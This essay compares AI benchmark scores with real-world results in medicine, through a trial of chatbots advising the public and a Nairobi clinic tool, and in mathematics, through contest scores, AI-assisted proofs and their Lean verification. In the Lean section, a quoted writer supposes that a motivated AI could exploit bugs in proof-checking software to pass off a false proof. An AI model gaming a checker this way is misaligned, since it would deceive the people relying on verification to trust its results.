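Without the model, the 50 summaries would take 3,000 minutes. The firm saves 1,220 minutes, or about 24 minutes per summary. The general formula is

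saving per task = T − i − c − f × r − g × T

where T is the time the task takes by hand, i is the time for instructions and c the time for checking. A share f of the tasks needs corrections that take r minutes each, and an employee has to redo a share g. Here that is 60 − 5 − 15 − 0.24 × 25 − 0.16 × 60, which comes to 24.4.

Uncertainty about checking time matters more here than uncertainty about the acceptance rate. If the true acceptance rate were only 46%, and all the additional failures had to be redone, the saving would fall to about 16 minutes per summary. If checking took 40 minutes instead of 15, there would be no saving even with 60% accepted, and a firm that measured only the acceptance rate would not notice.

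Mistakes that the checkers miss also reduce the time saved. If two of the 30 accepted summaries each contain an error that later takes five hours to fix, that adds 600 minutes and halves the saving. With only 50 tasks, the firm may not see a rare error of this kind. Even if it sees none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Finally, the firm can give the model the graders' comments and have it revise the 20 summaries they rejected. If 10 of the revisions pass, the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80%. The second round also takes time to check, which the firm should add to the table before deciding whether the revisions are worthwhile.

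## Exam scores compared with clinical use and mathematical research

In the insurance firm's trial, an experienced employee gives the model a complete claim file and can tell whether the summary is right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has no file, may leave out the symptom that matters, and usually can't check the answer. Medical exams don't test for these difficulties, because each question includes the facts needed to answer it.

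### Chatbots and members of the public

Developers mostly test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. The most widely used set is MedQA, which is multiple-choice and has a pass mark of about 60%. Leading models now get nearly perfect scores on exams of this kind. As with the bar exam, a pass is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, but it shows that the model knows a lot of medicine.

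Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people can use LLMs' medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

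The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. One group used GPT-4o, another Meta's Llama 3 and a third Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

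The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

| Named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
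| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded less than 48% of the time. Bean and colleagues understate this result in their abstract, where they describe the chatbot users as "no better than the control group".

The groups didn't differ in how often they chose the right course of action by more than chance would explain. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and most mistakes were dangerous because they treated the problem as less urgent than it was. Working alone, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. They could nearly always name a plausible illness but were often wrong about whether the patient needed a hospital.

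### Where the conversations failed

The middle row of the table helps show where accuracy was lost. The models' average fell from 94.9% to about 69% when they had to rely on what a participant told them. The participants' final answers then scored at least 34 points lower than the models' suggestions.

The first loss came mostly from missing information. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down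 in a dark room.

The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, a difference that may be due to chance, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

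The researchers selected 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA about the illnesses in the study and found that the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some illnesses had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points. But chance can't explain why, for every illness, the models scored higher on the exam questions than their users did at naming conditions.

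Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and varied much less than people do. For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. A developer who tested a medical chatbot this way would have thought it much safer than it was.

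A major limitation of the study is its age. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026, when all three models were out of date. A newer model might ask more questions and give one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, which would address both failures. Bean and colleagues think newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it's unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants also weren't ill, but were paid £2.25 to read about somebody else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe it better, or might panic.

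### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

AI has done better when its users were professionals who didn't have to ask it anything. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. It checks the patient's history, diagnosis and treatment for possible errors and alerts the clinician only if it finds one. The clinician then decides what to do.

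OpenAI and Penda studied AI Consult over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 20 visits out of 100, those with it would make one in about 17.

According to *Editor's Pick*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, the study randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups, and OpenAI funded it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but independent physicians judged which visits contained errors. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, told TIME that a study of thousands of patients in a real-world setting set a powerful precedent. The error rates don't measure how many patients recovered sooner.

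Having a professional use the model isn't enough by itself to improve results. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped physicians only marginally with diagnosis. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. AI Consult's design probably matters more. The clinician has already examined the patient and written down the findings, so the model doesn't depend on a worried person's first message. The model also has to flag a specific problem, which is easier to act on than a list of illnesses.

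The Nairobi study shows that a model can reduce errors in real care if someone builds the right system around it. It doesn't show that exam scores predict clinical benefit, because it tested one tool and didn't compare models with different scores. Neither study used a model from 2026.

### From contest answers to research proofs

In mathematics, contest scores at first overstated models' ability and later gave little indication of how much they were about to achieve. By early 2025, several public models did well on AIME, but its 30 problems a year are too few for a precise score, and each answer is only a whole number from 0 to 999. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which takes the best AIME contestants, requires complete written proofs. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich gave the new USAMO problems to leading models and had experts mark the proofs. The models could often find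 the right number without being able to show why it was right, and most of them earned less than 5% of the marks.

Even so, AI was already making some progress on research problems where a computer can score each attempt, such as packing shapes into a small space. By late May, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. AlphaEvolve is suited to problems that can be scored this way, so it could be useful without writing an olympiad proof.

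In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems with full proofs. Neither system was available to the public at the time. The best public model that the ETH Zurich researchers tested on the same problems got 31% of the marks, too few for a bronze medal. So the rise from under 5% to gold in four months came partly from comparing public models with unreleased ones. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100%, AFP reported.

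Research results followed quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x (the natural logarithm of x) is prime. Adding up those chances predicts about 78,630 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this prediction stays small, growing roughly like the square root of the number you count up to.

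Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that the important zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove this, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of them lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6%.

In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had been sharing rumours about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

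On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. Moshkovitz found that the proof uses a completely new construction. She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

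Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

### How to check 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. It is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it within about a day.

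*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes three checks on Alpöge's proof. First, the files have to compile without errors, and dozens of people confirmed that they do. Second, the proof has to prove the right statement, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of an easier one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved. Third, several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the reasoning itself. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes.

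Proof-checking software can have bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that past bugs in Lean allowed people to "prove" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such a bug. He saw no sign of that here and bet that the proof would stand. The later certification addresses much of this concern, because two of the checking programs have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result if standard set theory is sound.

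When Aaronson wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI mathematical result that came with a Lean certificate, but several results without one had been withdrawn. Some of that difference may exist because some results are easier to put into Lean than others.

### What the contest scores had foretold

AIME scores were a poor guide to whether a model could write a proof. The olympiad results were better evidence because they came from full proofs of new problems, and research breakthroughs did follow. But hardly anyone predicted from those results what happened in autumn 2026.

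*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In July 2026, the month of the perfect olympiad scores, forecasters expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before Alpöge's announcement, they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those numbers suggest, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, estimating the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

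One reason is that an olympiad has a maximum score. Its six problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. A system that can barely solve them all gets the same 100% as one that could also settle a question mathematicians have worked on for 160 years. The score was therefore a minimum for what the systems could do, but many readers seem to have treated it as an estimate.

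The contest didn't show who would succeed at research either. Huawei and Xiaohongshu had the perfect scores, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced the famous proofs. Results closer to research gave better warning. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could already solve most of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which are far beyond a school contest. Claude's failed attempt in August was an even better clue, because it produced a new theorem about the same zeros. Before the full proof, AI had also shown that every important zero is within 3/8 of the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2.

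A fair objection to the list of 372 results is that AI companies announce their successes, and that out of thousands of open problems a few famous ones will happen to suit a machine. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it had attempted, which readers need to judge the success rate. The objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had for decades named that problem in advance as the one to watch.

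### The model a customer can buy

OpenAI's October results came from an internal model, so subscribers couldn't reproduce them with the models then on sale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription at the time, though a few results may have taken far more. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Plenty of customers could afford three hours of computing, so the main obstacle was access to the model, which OpenAI said it was working to release.

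The Riemann proof needed more than one prompt. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November, and he describes dividing the work with Claude. He noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the full problem that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A subscriber with the same model but without his training might not have known which problem to steer it towards.

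### Proofs and diagnoses

The contrast between the two fields is partly due to the age of the models. The medical trial used general chatbots from 2024, which weren't good at olympiad proofs either, while the major proofs came from models two years newer. Repeating Bean's trial with those newer models would show how much of the gap remains. There are still reasons to expect high scores to lead to useful results more easily in mathematics than in medicine.

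A computer can reject wrong proofs, so a system can fail many times and still be useful. If a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 500 of them will produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker will identify it. This is the pass@k rule applied to proofs. The chatbots in the medical trial also had the right answer among their suggestions about two-thirds of the time, but the participants had no checker to identify it. A doctor may need days of tests to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and can't try 500 treatments to see which one works.

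The Riemann hypothesis was also fully stated before anyone gave it to a model, and everything needed to decide it follows from definitions already in Mathlib. A model advising a patient, however, has only the details the patient mentions. When given the whole scenario, the 2024 models named a relevant condition nearly 95% of the time, so for that task missing information mattered much more than missing medical knowledge. They did worse at choosing how urgently to act, even with all the facts.

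Results depend on the user in both fields, but a mistake harms a patient more than a mathematician. If Alpöge had steered Claude in the wrong direction, he would have lost some time, and the checker would have stopped him from publishing a false proof. A patient who misunderstands a chatbot may stay at home with a bleed around the brain.

Mathematicians need to understand a proof before they can build on it, so in this respect their position is closer to the patients'. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, almost nobody had understood any of them. He expects people to take years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof. Alpöge is more hopeful and thinks others will massively simplify the argument, probably very soon.
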